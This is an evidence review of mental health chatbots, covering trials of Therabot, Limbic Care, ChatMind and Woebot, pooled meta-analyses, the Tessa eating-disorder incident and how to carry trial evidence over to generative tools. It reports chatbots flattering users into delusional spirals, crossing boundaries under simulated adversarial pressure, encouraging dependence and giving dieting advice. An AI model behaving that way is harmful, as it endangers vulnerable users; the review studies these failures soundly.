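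Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the trials. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Sohn and colleagues of 39 randomised trials, with effects of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. Sohn's team judged 35 of the 39 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants can tell whether they are having a conversation. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers 11 trials and rates none at high risk. Its reviewers judged the measurement of outcomes to be sound in every trial, even though all 11 relied on the PHQ-9, which participants fill in themselves. People who know they have the chatbot and hope it works may well report milder symptoms, so the stricter judgement seems better. Even the more lenient review rated the certainty of its evidence as very low, because the trials' results varied and unfavourable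 trials may have gone unpublished.

### How many generative tools have reached an efficacy trial

In a 2025 review, Hua and colleagues sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 by whether they tested only that the software worked, only that people would use it, or whether symptoms improved. By 2024, chatbots built on language models accounted for 45 per cent of new studies. Only 16 per cent of the studies of these chatbots tested whether symptoms improved, compared with 47 per cent of all 160 studies.

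The 16 per cent is a share of published studies, though people often quote it as the share of generative tools that have had a proper trial. The count leaves out companies that have published nothing, so the share of products on sale that have had such a trial is probably lower.

*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage study of a chatbot for students in Switzerland. The team offered the app to 100 students through a university counselling service. Forty-seven accepted, 20 used it enough for the team to analyse, and six completed the final survey. There was no comparison group. Counsellors did not offer the app to students they thought were at high risk, and the team excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm. Students wrote most in the early morning and late at night, when counsellors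 are hard to reach, but the team could not tell from this design whether the conversations helped.

### Therabot against a waitlist

The strongest result for a generative tool comes from Dartmouth College, where researchers have been developing a chatbot called Therabot since 2019. They further trained a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had prepared, a project that took more than 100,000 hours of human work. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many fell into more than one group.

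Chance put 106 people in the Therabot group and 104 on a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day. For another four weeks they could go on using it without prompts, while the others kept waiting. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the results for each condition:

- Depression: PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waitlist after four weeks. After eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2.
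- Anxiety: the effect size was 0.84 after four weeks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 after eight, on a different questionnaire from the GAD-7.
- Weight concerns, in connection with eating disorders: the effect size was 0.82 after four weeks (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 after eight (0.07 to 1.18).

These effects are large by the usual convention and several times the pooled figures for scripted tools. But the intervals are wide, especially for weight concerns, where the true effect at eight weeks could be close to zero.

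Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the trial's best-known figures, which are that Therabot's users had a 51 per cent reduction in depressive symptoms, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns about eating. Those percentages don't subtract the improvement in the waitlist group. At four weeks, the fall in that group's depression scores was more than 40 per cent of the fall in the Therabot group's. Because the groups were randomised, researchers can credit Therabot with the difference between them, which was about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. That is much less than a halving of depression, but it can still mean that a good number of people benefited noticeably, because the suggested threshold of 5 points for a clinically significant change applies to one person's scores rather than to a group average.

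Heinz and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the group used the chatbot, sending an average of 260 messages each over about six hours. Participants rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Only seven people left the study, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

Supervision is harder to set aside, because the trial tested Therabot together with a team of people checking what it wrote. Staff read its replies after they were sent and contacted participants when a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times, for example after it had given medical advice. A clinic that installed such a chatbot without the team would be using something nobody has tested. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy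 Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

The Mental Elf adds reservations about the sample. About 27 per cent of participants were already receiving treatment and most were well educated. People who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy study are also presumably open to the idea. The study was not blinded, and Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control.

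No such result has appeared yet. In July 2026 Dartmouth said that several more trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start, but gave no findings. In August, Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether it would go on sale.

### Limbic Care and ChatMind against other help

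Two trials published in 2026 gave the comparison group something to use. The first tested Limbic Care, a commercial hybrid tool that teaches CBT exercises through conversation. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, assigned 540 American adults to use either Limbic Care or a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises for six weeks. The participants had elevated scores for anxiety or depression and no current therapist. The company's researchers ran the trial and paid participants for completing surveys but not for using the materials.

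People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their symptoms did not improve more with the app than with the workbook. The researchers had predicted that the app would do better on both use and symptoms. The result is good evidence against treating engagement as a stand-in for benefit.

It is less clear that the app and the workbook are equally good. The team first planned a non-inferiority trial, which could have tested that, but then analysed the data for superiority. The trial also had no untreated group, so both groups may have improved mainly with time. Starting scores averaged around 10 on both questionnaires, which left limited room for either product to show an effect.

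The team based the size of the trial on records of 240 patients at an English NHS therapy service that offered Limbic Care. Patients who had chosen to install the app differed from those who had not by 0.8 points in how much their GAD-7 scores changed, and the team recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. The trial assigned the app at random and found no such gap. The patients in the records may have benefited because they also had a therapist, or the ones who installed the app may have been more motivated to begin with. The larger fall in anxiety among people who chose the app's guided sessions may likewise reflect who chose them, so it needs testing in another trial.

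The second trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared ChatMind with ChatGPT. ChatMind is a generative tool that leads users through solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment built around small steps towards a goal. The researchers recruited 185 adults, none in psychiatric treatment, and analysed the 147 who gave usable answers at the start. Over three weeks, 44 were to complete nine ChatMind sessions and 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

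Both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone on the PHQ-9, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant advantage on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale, which also measures how far low mood interferes with life. The disagreement between the two depression scales is a reason to treat the PHQ-9 result with some caution.

ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any measure, but the trial was far too small to show that therapeutic design adds nothing to a general chatbot. Its sample size calculation assumed an effect of 1.24, much larger than any likely difference between two chatbots. Only 39 per cent of ChatMind's users completed every session, compared with 62 per cent of ChatGPT's. The groups also ended up uneven, although the plan was to make them equal. The abstract describes people as joining their groups before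 the first questionnaire. If so, those who left at that point may have unbalanced the comparison. Still, the trial gives good reason to ask any maker of a therapy chatbot whether its product does more for patients than a general one they can already use for free.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a longer study, in which access to a generative chatbot also did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) calls what seems to be the same product a health chatbot, so it may have offered general information rather than therapy. That would make the result less relevant to a tool like Therabot.

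### Pooled results for generative tools

There are few good trials, so averaging across all of them is appealing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.30 on problems such as depression, anxiety and stress. The confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.59, so its lower end is barely above zero.

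The prediction interval matters more to a buyer because it estimates where the true effect would probably fall in a new setting similar to those already studied. Here it runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so patients at the next service to introduce a generative chatbot might do very much better, no better, or considerably worse than they would have without it.

One reason for the spread is that the 14 trials have little in common. Two took place in English-speaking courses and measured students' anxiety. Two gave surgical patients information about a knee replacement or an anaesthetic. Another consisted of 20 minutes with a chatbot. The review's table lists one product, Elomia, as running on RoBERTa, a model developers normally use to classify text, not write it. Therabot and Limbic Care are both in the pool, but we can learn little about either from an average over such a mixture.

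Zhang and colleagues report 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes they list for the 14 trials add up to about 2,400. The larger figure probably counts the same people again for each outcome.

When the team looked for patterns, chatbots that mainly offered company and emotional support had much larger effects than task-oriented ones, including those that deliver structured exercises. The average effect of the task-oriented chatbots was almost exactly zero. With 14 trials, this is a weak finding, though it would be troubling for anyone who sells chatbot-delivered CBT if it held up. None of the trials was at low risk of bias, and the team estimated that trials with significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to be included as trials without them.

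Zhang and colleagues also left out trials whose control group used a chatbot. A clinic deciding whether to replace a scripted tool with a generative one needs that comparison, so the 0.30 does not help it.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a review that separates the two kinds of tool, reports a higher average effect on depression for generative tools (0.41) than for scripted ones (0.27). But the interval for generative tools runs from −0.73 to 1.55, so the data are compatible with both serious harm and a very large benefit. The two averages also come from different trials with different participants and controls. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the averages even if it made no difference whether the words were scripted or generated.

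More trials have brought the estimate down. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. The effect on depression was 0.21, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41, but a more cautious statistical method widened that interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant. Fourteen of the trials were at high risk of bias and two were at low risk. Few trials followed people beyond three months, and most reported little about safety.

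Yesil concludes that health systems may overpay for language models when simpler scripted products achieve equivalent results. The warning about cost is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the two kinds of tool work equally well. The existing trials have only failed to establish a difference between them.

### Woebot with and without generated text

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports the closest thing to a direct test, a two-week trial that Woebot Health ran in October 2023. The company assigned 160 American adults to two versions of one product. A language model wrote some of the sentences in the version that 81 of them used, and the other 79 used the scripted original. Both versions asked users how they felt and why, then led them through either a gratitude journal or an exercise for challenging negative thoughts.

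The guardrails worked in sequence: a classifier for concerning language, a classifier for off-topic messages, written rules for the model, the vendor's filter, and a final check of format and banned words. Engineers had hand-labelled Woebot's questions and testers' answers and used them to train the off-topic classifier, so that it would accept a typing error such as "maybr" but reject "dndkfaie". Clinicians had helped to write the rules, which included an instruction for the model to apologise and repeat its request if it could not answer. The later checks mattered because a model can disobey written rules. Microsoft, which hosted the model, supplied the filter for hateful, sexual or violent content and language about self-harm. The search for banned words could not catch a bad idea expressed in ordinary language.

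Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a life situation, a current mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no violations. After the trial, two members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies, the lead investigator settled their disagreements, and every reply passed.

That perfect score depends on what counted as a failure. The reviewers checked for advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to unrelated questions. They passed four replies that they considered undesirable. One was the remark about being hungover and "creating memories", and the other three were replies in Spanish to a user who had typed in Spanish. The paper's results section says the Spanish replies broke no guardrail, but its limitations section calls them guardrail breaks. The score therefore shows that the model kept to a short list of prohibitions in a few narrow exercises. It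 does not measure whether the replies were good therapy, and 2,207 replies without a failure cannot rule out a rare dangerous one.

The most striking difference between the versions was in how well they summarised users' problems. After a user described a problem, the program summed it up and asked whether it had understood. Users of the generative version agreed in 286 of 292 cases, or 98 per cent, and users of the scripted version in 178 of 258, or 69 per cent. This is an advantage in conversation, and it makes sense because a model can build its summary from the user's own words, while a script has to choose from set categories. But agreeing with a summary doesn't mean that a user is recovering, and some people may say yes just to move on.

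Satisfaction was similar for the two versions, averaging 23.5 with generated text and 24.0 without, and both groups rated their bond with the chatbot at 3.9 by the end. Users of the generative version had fewer sessions (10.7 compared with 12.7) and fewer exchanges. The company suggests that better understanding made the conversations more efficient, but users may equally have found less reason to come back.

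Participants did not know which version they had, and the blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66 per cent identified their version correctly, compared with 34 per cent in the scripted group. If they had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group believed they were using generative AI. Hope about the new technology therefore probably affected both groups similarly. A waitlist trial cannot balance the groups' hopes in this way.

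The trial has limits that matter a great deal for a treatment claim. Woebot Health did not recruit enough people to detect differences between the versions, and it did not compare changes in depression or anxiety, so the trial does not show whether generated text changed how effective the product was. It excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. There were no serious adverse events, but the excluded people were the most likely to test the first guardrail. The classifier flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the generative group and a sixth of the scripted group, but the paper does not report how many worrying messages the classifier missed.

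All the authors worked for Woebot Health, which had designed the product, written the rules and judged the replies. The model that generated most of the replies, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, is several generations old. A newer model might follow the rules better but behave differently in ways the rules do not cover.

### What the trials establish for each kind of tool

The table gives the main controlled trials. Effect sizes favour the chatbot unless the entry states otherwise.

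| Trial | Kind of tool | Participants | Comparison | Length | Effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, 2017 | Scripted | 70 students | Written information | 2 weeks | Depression 0.44 |
| Ten topic chatbots (Tong and colleagues) | Scripted | 285 adults from the general public | Waitlist | 10 days | Depression 0.26, not significant at follow-up |
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | Generative, with staff reading replies | 210 adults with clinical symptoms or at high risk | Waitlist | 4 weeks, then 4 without prompts | Depression 3.5 PHQ-9 points, anxiety 0.84, weight concerns 0.82 at 4 weeks |
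| ChatMind and ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | Generative | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | Questionnaires only, and each other | 3 weeks | PHQ-9 depression 0.47 and 0.44 against questionnaires, no significant difference between chatbots |
| Limbic Care (McFadyen and colleagues) | Hybrid | 540 adults with raised scores | Workbook with the same content | 6 weeks | No significant difference |
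| Woebot with generated text, 2023 | Hybrid | 160 adults | Scripted version | 2 weeks | Not compared |

Scripted tools probably reduce depressive symptoms a little over a few weeks, compared with a waitlist or reading material. Their effect on anxiety is smaller and less certain. Hardly anyone has tested whether the benefit lasts.

One trial of a generative tool, in which staff checked the replies, shows a large short-term benefit over a waitlist. Pooled estimates for generative tools are much smaller and may be compatible with no effect. None of these trials shows that a generative tool treats patients safely without supervision, or that it reduces symptoms more than a scripted one does.

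Hybrid tools can hold people's attention longer than a workbook and reflect their problems more accurately than a script. Neither advantage has yet been shown to improve symptoms.

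## Judging whether evidence for a scripted tool carries over

Makers of generative tools often have no good trial of their own product, so they cite trials of scripted tools, sometimes an earlier version of the same app. NICE accepts results from a similar product if the maker can explain why they apply. In that explanation, the maker has to answer the following argument.

1. A trial supports a claim about the intervention its participants received.
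2. Participants in a trial of a scripted tool all received content from one finite list. They took different branches, but the next user will read sentences from the same list.
3. A generative tool composes new sentences for each user, and nobody in the older trial read them.
4. The older result therefore applies to the generative tool only if separate evidence shows that the new sentences do the same work as the old ones.

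A generative tool may well help people more than the script it replaces, but a trial of the script cannot establish that. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) takes the same view and adds that results for one version of an AI chatbot may not hold for the next. Similarly, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA thinks its own tests, designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", may not suit generative devices.

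### Generated content that leaves the treatment

Some treatments depend on responses that a helpful language model tends not to give. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with it until they learn that they can bear the distress. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions. In one, a patient is reliving a car crash and shaking. A therapist following the protocol would ask for a distress rating and let the patient continue describing the memory. The model Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. The reply is kind, but it helps the patient escape the memory, a habit that prolonged exposure is meant to break.

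Three other language models scored the replies. In the 175 scenarios classed as close to a crisis, the four models' average scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's distress, but only from 0.23 to 0.57 for following the protocol. Three of them used the phrase "you are safe" in more than a third of their replies. Some gave crisis hotlines in the middle of an exercise. One repeatedly treated memories as current emergencies, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to obey the authorities on the scene. The team also tried CBT exercises for re-examining negative thoughts. One model completed 92 per cent of these tasks but only 71 per cent of the more severe versions.

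The judges disagreed about which replies were therapeutically appropriate, with the strictest giving an average of 0.52 and the most lenient 0.90. They also scored every reply as if a therapist were running the session. An app talking to someone who is alone at night might be right to break off an exposure exercise, although in that case it probably shouldn't offer exposure at all. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training but didn't compare a model before and after it, so the cause is an inference. The evidence for a gap between warmth and following the protocol is stronger, since the judges agreed closely on acknowledgment and moderately on protocol. A high empathy rating therefore can't show that a chatbot still delivers the tested treatment.

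### A wider range of problems

A scripted tool steers the conversation. For example, it asks about sleep, the user answers about sleep, and most other remarks get a stock reply. A tool that can discuss anything gives people a reason to tell it more, including things the scripted tool never had to handle in the older trial.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users (roughly 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT is a general product, but at the same rate a product with 10,000 weekly users would have about 15 users a week who showed such signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a product for depression would presumably have more. Trials often exclude such people,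 as Woebot Health's did, so there may be no earlier evidence about them to carry over, whether the product's text is scripted or generated.

### Drift and agreement in long conversations

Evidence from the start of a conversation may not hold for the rest of it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs of long conversations, a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict its later behaviour. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness on medical questions. Models that first declined to choose an answer then accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as right ones, in up to half of cases.

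Conversations that resemble therapy may be especially likely to make a model drift from its default, assistant-like character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had one model play the user and tracked another's internal activity along a direction that corresponds to that character. All three models tested moved away from it in therapy conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, though Llama moved less in therapy. This suggests that a model's tenth reply to a distressed user comes from a somewhat different internal state than its first, but the shift doesn't by itself make the reply harmful.

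Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined chatbots' replies in *The Slow Drift of Support*. They wrote profiles of 50 virtual patients and had a language model play each one in conversations of up to 20 turns with three commercial chatbots. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for instance by guaranteeing that everything would be fine, taking on a professional's role or endorsing a harmful belief. When the virtual patient followed a fixed path of rising pressure, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87 per cent of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When it adapted its pressure to each reply, the rate was 88 per cent and the average turn 4.6. About half of the breaches were guarantees. Even harmless-sounding reassurance, when repeated, can feed the cycle of checking that treatment for panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder tries to stop.

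The study is weaker evidence of drift than its title implies. The fixed path began with small talk and left the hard requests for later, so the late breaches may reflect those requests rather than the length of the conversation. The adaptive version produced breaches quickly, which suggests that pressure can break a boundary without a long conversation. The virtual patients were also told to push, unlike most real patients, and one language model played the patient, planned the pressure and judged the result. The breach rates are therefore not estimates for ordinary users, but they do show that a test of single replies would miss most of these failures.

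Users can also exert pressure without meaning to, because models tend to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the idea that colleagues are plotting against them, and treats each agreeing reply as twice as likely if the plot is real. Each reply doubles the odds, so five replies raise them from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, and the user is then 78 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed anyway, its replies contained no information about the plot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of such a loop, in which agreement can mislead even a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The model establishes a possible mechanism, but a clinic cannot use it to estimate how often that mechanism operates. The almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line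 Project, a support group, cannot provide that rate either, because nobody knows how many users they came from.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real chat logs and found that more than a third of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The researchers also counted reflective summaries, another third or so of the messages, as sycophantic. But summarising what someone has said is a standard counselling skill, and the one at which generated text clearly beat Woebot's script. The problem starts when the chatbot reflects everything the user says without questioning any of it. CBT asks a person who types "I'm useless" to test the thought. A chatbot skips that test if it agrees, or if it replies that the user is wonderful.

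Complaints won't reliably expose sycophancy, because some people like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern in about 9 per cent of them. Other users, including one who claimed to be a practitioner, described the validation as good for their mental health.

### Users who give the tool another role

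People who treated a scripted tool as a workbook may treat its generative successor as a friend or a therapist. One virtual patient in a study by Cheng and colleagues was a newly sober man who distrusted doctors and wanted a private sponsor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to hold him strictly to account every night, in confidence. About a fifth of the breaches across the study involved taking on a professional role, and about another eighth involved language that encouraged dependence.

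Evidence from real patients is more limited. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients whose attachment to AI tools undermined their plans to see more people. A trial that measured only symptoms over a few weeks could miss this harm, and the harm would rarely occur in a trial of a script that nobody would mistake for a companion.

### Tessa, before and after the upgrade

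Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows how a trial result can remain associated with a product's name after the product has changed. Researchers at several American universities based it on Student Bodies, an online CBT programme that had worked better when a human moderator encouraged its users. Moderators are expensive, so the team rewrote the programme as an introduction and eight scripted conversations. These ran on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. The company also supplied some functions of its own, including one that responded to users' questions.

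The team first read transcripts instead of assuming that the evidence for Student Bodies would carry over to a chatbot. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. One user wrote that they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, and the chatbot, Tessa, praised them for recognising a moment of confidence. The team replaced such stock praise with neutral wording and used an algorithm to sort comments by tone and choose among written replies accordingly. They found only minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of comments. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

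*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial that assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot Tessa or a waitlist and followed them for six months. Tessa slightly reduced concerns about weight and shape, with effect sizes of 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six. It made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had taken on thinness as an ideal. The odds of staying below the threshold for an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa as on the waitlist.

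In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. NEDA meant it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later that year Cass upgraded its chatbots with what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new answers.

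The public heard a different description. In May 2023, as NEDA prepared to close its telephone helpline, Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot* quoted a spokesperson as saying of Tessa, "It can't go off script." The reporter tried the chatbot and found it stiff and often silent, so a quick check would not have revealed the new feature. Days later Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a history of anorexia, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It replied that its role was to support people struggling with them, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, although NEDA had not meant it for that group. Tessa went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week, tracking calories and weighing in daily. NEDA took it offline on 30 May.

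The people involved still disagreed about much of this when reporters spoke to them:

- **Permission for the upgrade.** NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said that the contract covered it.
- **The cause.** At first Thompson described Tessa as a "closed product" and passed on a report from Cass that bad actors had been trying to trick it. Off-message replies made up only 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 messages, she told VentureBeat. That is about 25 messages, and a rate per message doesn't reveal how many people received them.
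- **An earlier complaint.** In October 2022 Tessa had urged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that her team wrote it, in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). Cass's general chatbot, Tess, had a module of eating tips for depression, which *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* lists. The snack text may have come from there, but nobody has shown that it did.
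- **Whether Tessa was ever rule-based.** Sharp and colleagues argue that it was not, because it contained an AI algorithm, and they cite its cheerful reply to a user who hated their own appearance. But that reply was a fixed line, and the tone algorithm was part of the team's remedy for it. An algorithm that selects among written replies leaves a tool scripted.

The trial result still held for the eight conversations, but the trial had never covered the generated answers. NEDA could not have known to ask about them, since it said it believed the original closed system was still running. A buyer can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing how the tool produces its text.

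Ordinary guardrails might not have helped either. Rauws said the generated answers drew on authoritative sources and came with disclaimers. Doctors told the newspaper that a goal of losing one to two pounds a week can be safe for people who need to lose weight, but the advice was dangerous for the people reading it.

### Therapists, manuals and adherence

Health services rely on trials of CBT even though human therapists improvise what they say in each session, so it may seem unfair to demand fixed content from a chatbot.

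Psychotherapy researchers write a treatment manual, train therapists in it and check recordings to see whether the therapists followed it, so their trials do not test improvisation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054*, Szoke, Pridgen and Held propose a similar standard for AI tools and cite the one psychologists adopted in the 1990s. A "well-established" treatment needed at least two independent randomised trials, or strong single-case studies, in which the manualised treatment beat or equalled an established one. A treatment with one trial was only "possibly efficacious". By that standard, neither Tessa, which is scripted, nor Therabot would rate higher than "possibly efficacious".

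The checks cover adherence, which means delivering the components that the therapy prescribes, and competence, which means delivering them well for the particular patient. For CBT, trained raters commonly use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores 11 skills from 0 to 6. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) applied it to chatbots in ten-turn sessions with simulated patients. On a version of the scale running from 0 to 1, expert raters gave a small open model an average of 0.15, and 0.57 after it was trained on automatic scores for skill and safety. On the original scale, that is a rise from 0.9 to 3.4, where 3 means satisfactory. The rate of safety violations that the experts found fell from 0.38 to 0.20, which is still high for anything patients might use.

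A language model instructed to act as a therapist may deliver hardly any CBT, and training can change that. However, the average covers only nine of the 11 skills. The team dropped guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions) and the use of CBT techniques because its human raters agreed too little on them. Those are arguably the two skills that most distinguish CBT from sympathetic conversation.

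The comparison with therapists therefore supports applying evidence from trials of a manual to a chatbot if raters confirm that the chatbot follows the manual with the kinds of patients it will meet. The comparison is still incomplete, because a trial with thirty therapists averages over thirty people's habits, whereas one chatbot repeats the same bad habit with every patient. However, software can record every session, so adherence should be easier to check in a chatbot than in a clinic. Even if a chatbot follows the manual faithfully, patients may not get the full benefit, as Schuster and colleagues warned.

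### Keeping the programme and changing the words

A hybrid tool keeps most of the tested content if the order of sessions, the exercises and the crisis procedure stay as they were in the trial, and a model only rephrases the sentences in between.

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) describes a design in which experts write the core therapeutic content and the model predicts which therapeutic strategy fits the moment, then writes a matching reply. In a ten-day field study with 21 people, this version did about as well as one that followed full scripts, while using less than 40 per cent as much expert-written dialogue. The design is promising, but 21 people are far too few to show that the two versions are equally effective.

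Whether a change affects "only the wording" also depends on the treatment. One friendly introduction to a gratitude journal is probably as good as another, but in exposure therapy, adding "you are safe" can undo the exercise. Even when a maker keeps a tested programme intact, it can attach a feature that nobody has tested. Tessa's generated answers, for example, came from a feature outside its eight conversations.

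### What bridging evidence can establish

Regulators don't require a full set of trials every time a medical product changes. They approve a generic drug without repeating the original trials if it has the same active ingredient and reaches similar levels in the blood. This bridging evidence shows that results for one version of a product still hold for a changed version.

Bridging evidence can carry trial results over from a brand-name drug to a generic because pharmacologists know the active ingredient and can measure how much of it reaches the body. Chatbots have no equivalent measure. A fidelity score comes closest, but raters agree on it only moderately. Most trials of scripted tools also compared a whole package with a waitlist, so they don't show which part helped. Bridging evidence is therefore weaker for a chatbot than for a pill, and it is less able to replace a new trial when a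 change affects more of the tool.

A reviewer can still use the idea in an orderly way:

1. List every difference between the version in the trial and the version on offer, including added features, new groups of users and longer conversations.
2. For each difference, name the ingredient it touches, meaning the part of the treatment that plausibly produces the benefit or prevents harm. If nobody knows which part that is, assume that the change touches it.
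3. Name the evidence that would show the ingredient still works, and decide beforehand what result would count as failure.

Take a scripted CBT programme for depression with one sound trial behind it, and three changes that its maker might propose.

A maker might add generated empathy statements to a scripted programme, so that a model writes one or two sympathetic sentences after the user describes a bad day and the script then continues as before. This changes the programme's encouragement, which the history of Student Bodies suggests helps such programmes work. The generated sentences could well be better than the kind of stock praise that misfired in Tessa, but they could also agree with a user's self-criticism or promise that all will be well. Clinicians should read a large sample of them, weighted towards replies to messages that invite those mistakes, and the maker should compare how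 many users finish the programme with and without the generated text. If clinicians find the sentences acceptable and the completion rate doesn't fall, the trial of the scripted version can reasonably still count as evidence. It no longer does if users can reply to the sympathetic sentences and receive more of them, because the feature is then a conversation.

When the model writes the exercises, such as an experiment to test the thought "I'm useless", it changes the technique, which is supposed to produce much of the benefit in CBT. Raters who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each exercise should score a sample for adherence and competence, including exercises for severely depressed users. They should also judge whether each exercise suits the people who will receive it, since a tip about snacks may be harmless in a programme for low mood but harmful to someone with an eating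 disorder. Good scores might be enough for a wellbeing product. If the product claims to treat depression, the reviewer should also ask for a randomised trial, preferably a non-inferiority trial, that compares the effects of generated and human-written exercises on symptoms, because fidelity scores are too imprecise to support a treatment claim alone.

Free conversation, in which users can talk about anything for as long as they like, affects the treatment's content, its order, the amount each person receives and the relationship with the tool. The trial of the scripted tool therefore supports little more than the choice of CBT as a starting point. Testing with long simulated conversations can reveal some failures before patients encounter them, but showing that the treatment works requires a new trial, with people checking what the chatbot writes. Patricia Arean, a former division director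 at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that experts should monitor the fidelity of the dialogue during trials, and that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges needs a separate trial. Some makers will offer free conversation alongside the original programme. The programme's evidence still applies to users who complete it, so these makers should show how many still do when they can chat instead.

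## Testing the product before patients use it

A maker can gather much of the bridging evidence for a generative tool without exposing patients to it. The cheapest test is to ask the tool a list of questions. The maker can then simulate conversations, try to provoke bad replies, and have clinicians rate the transcripts.

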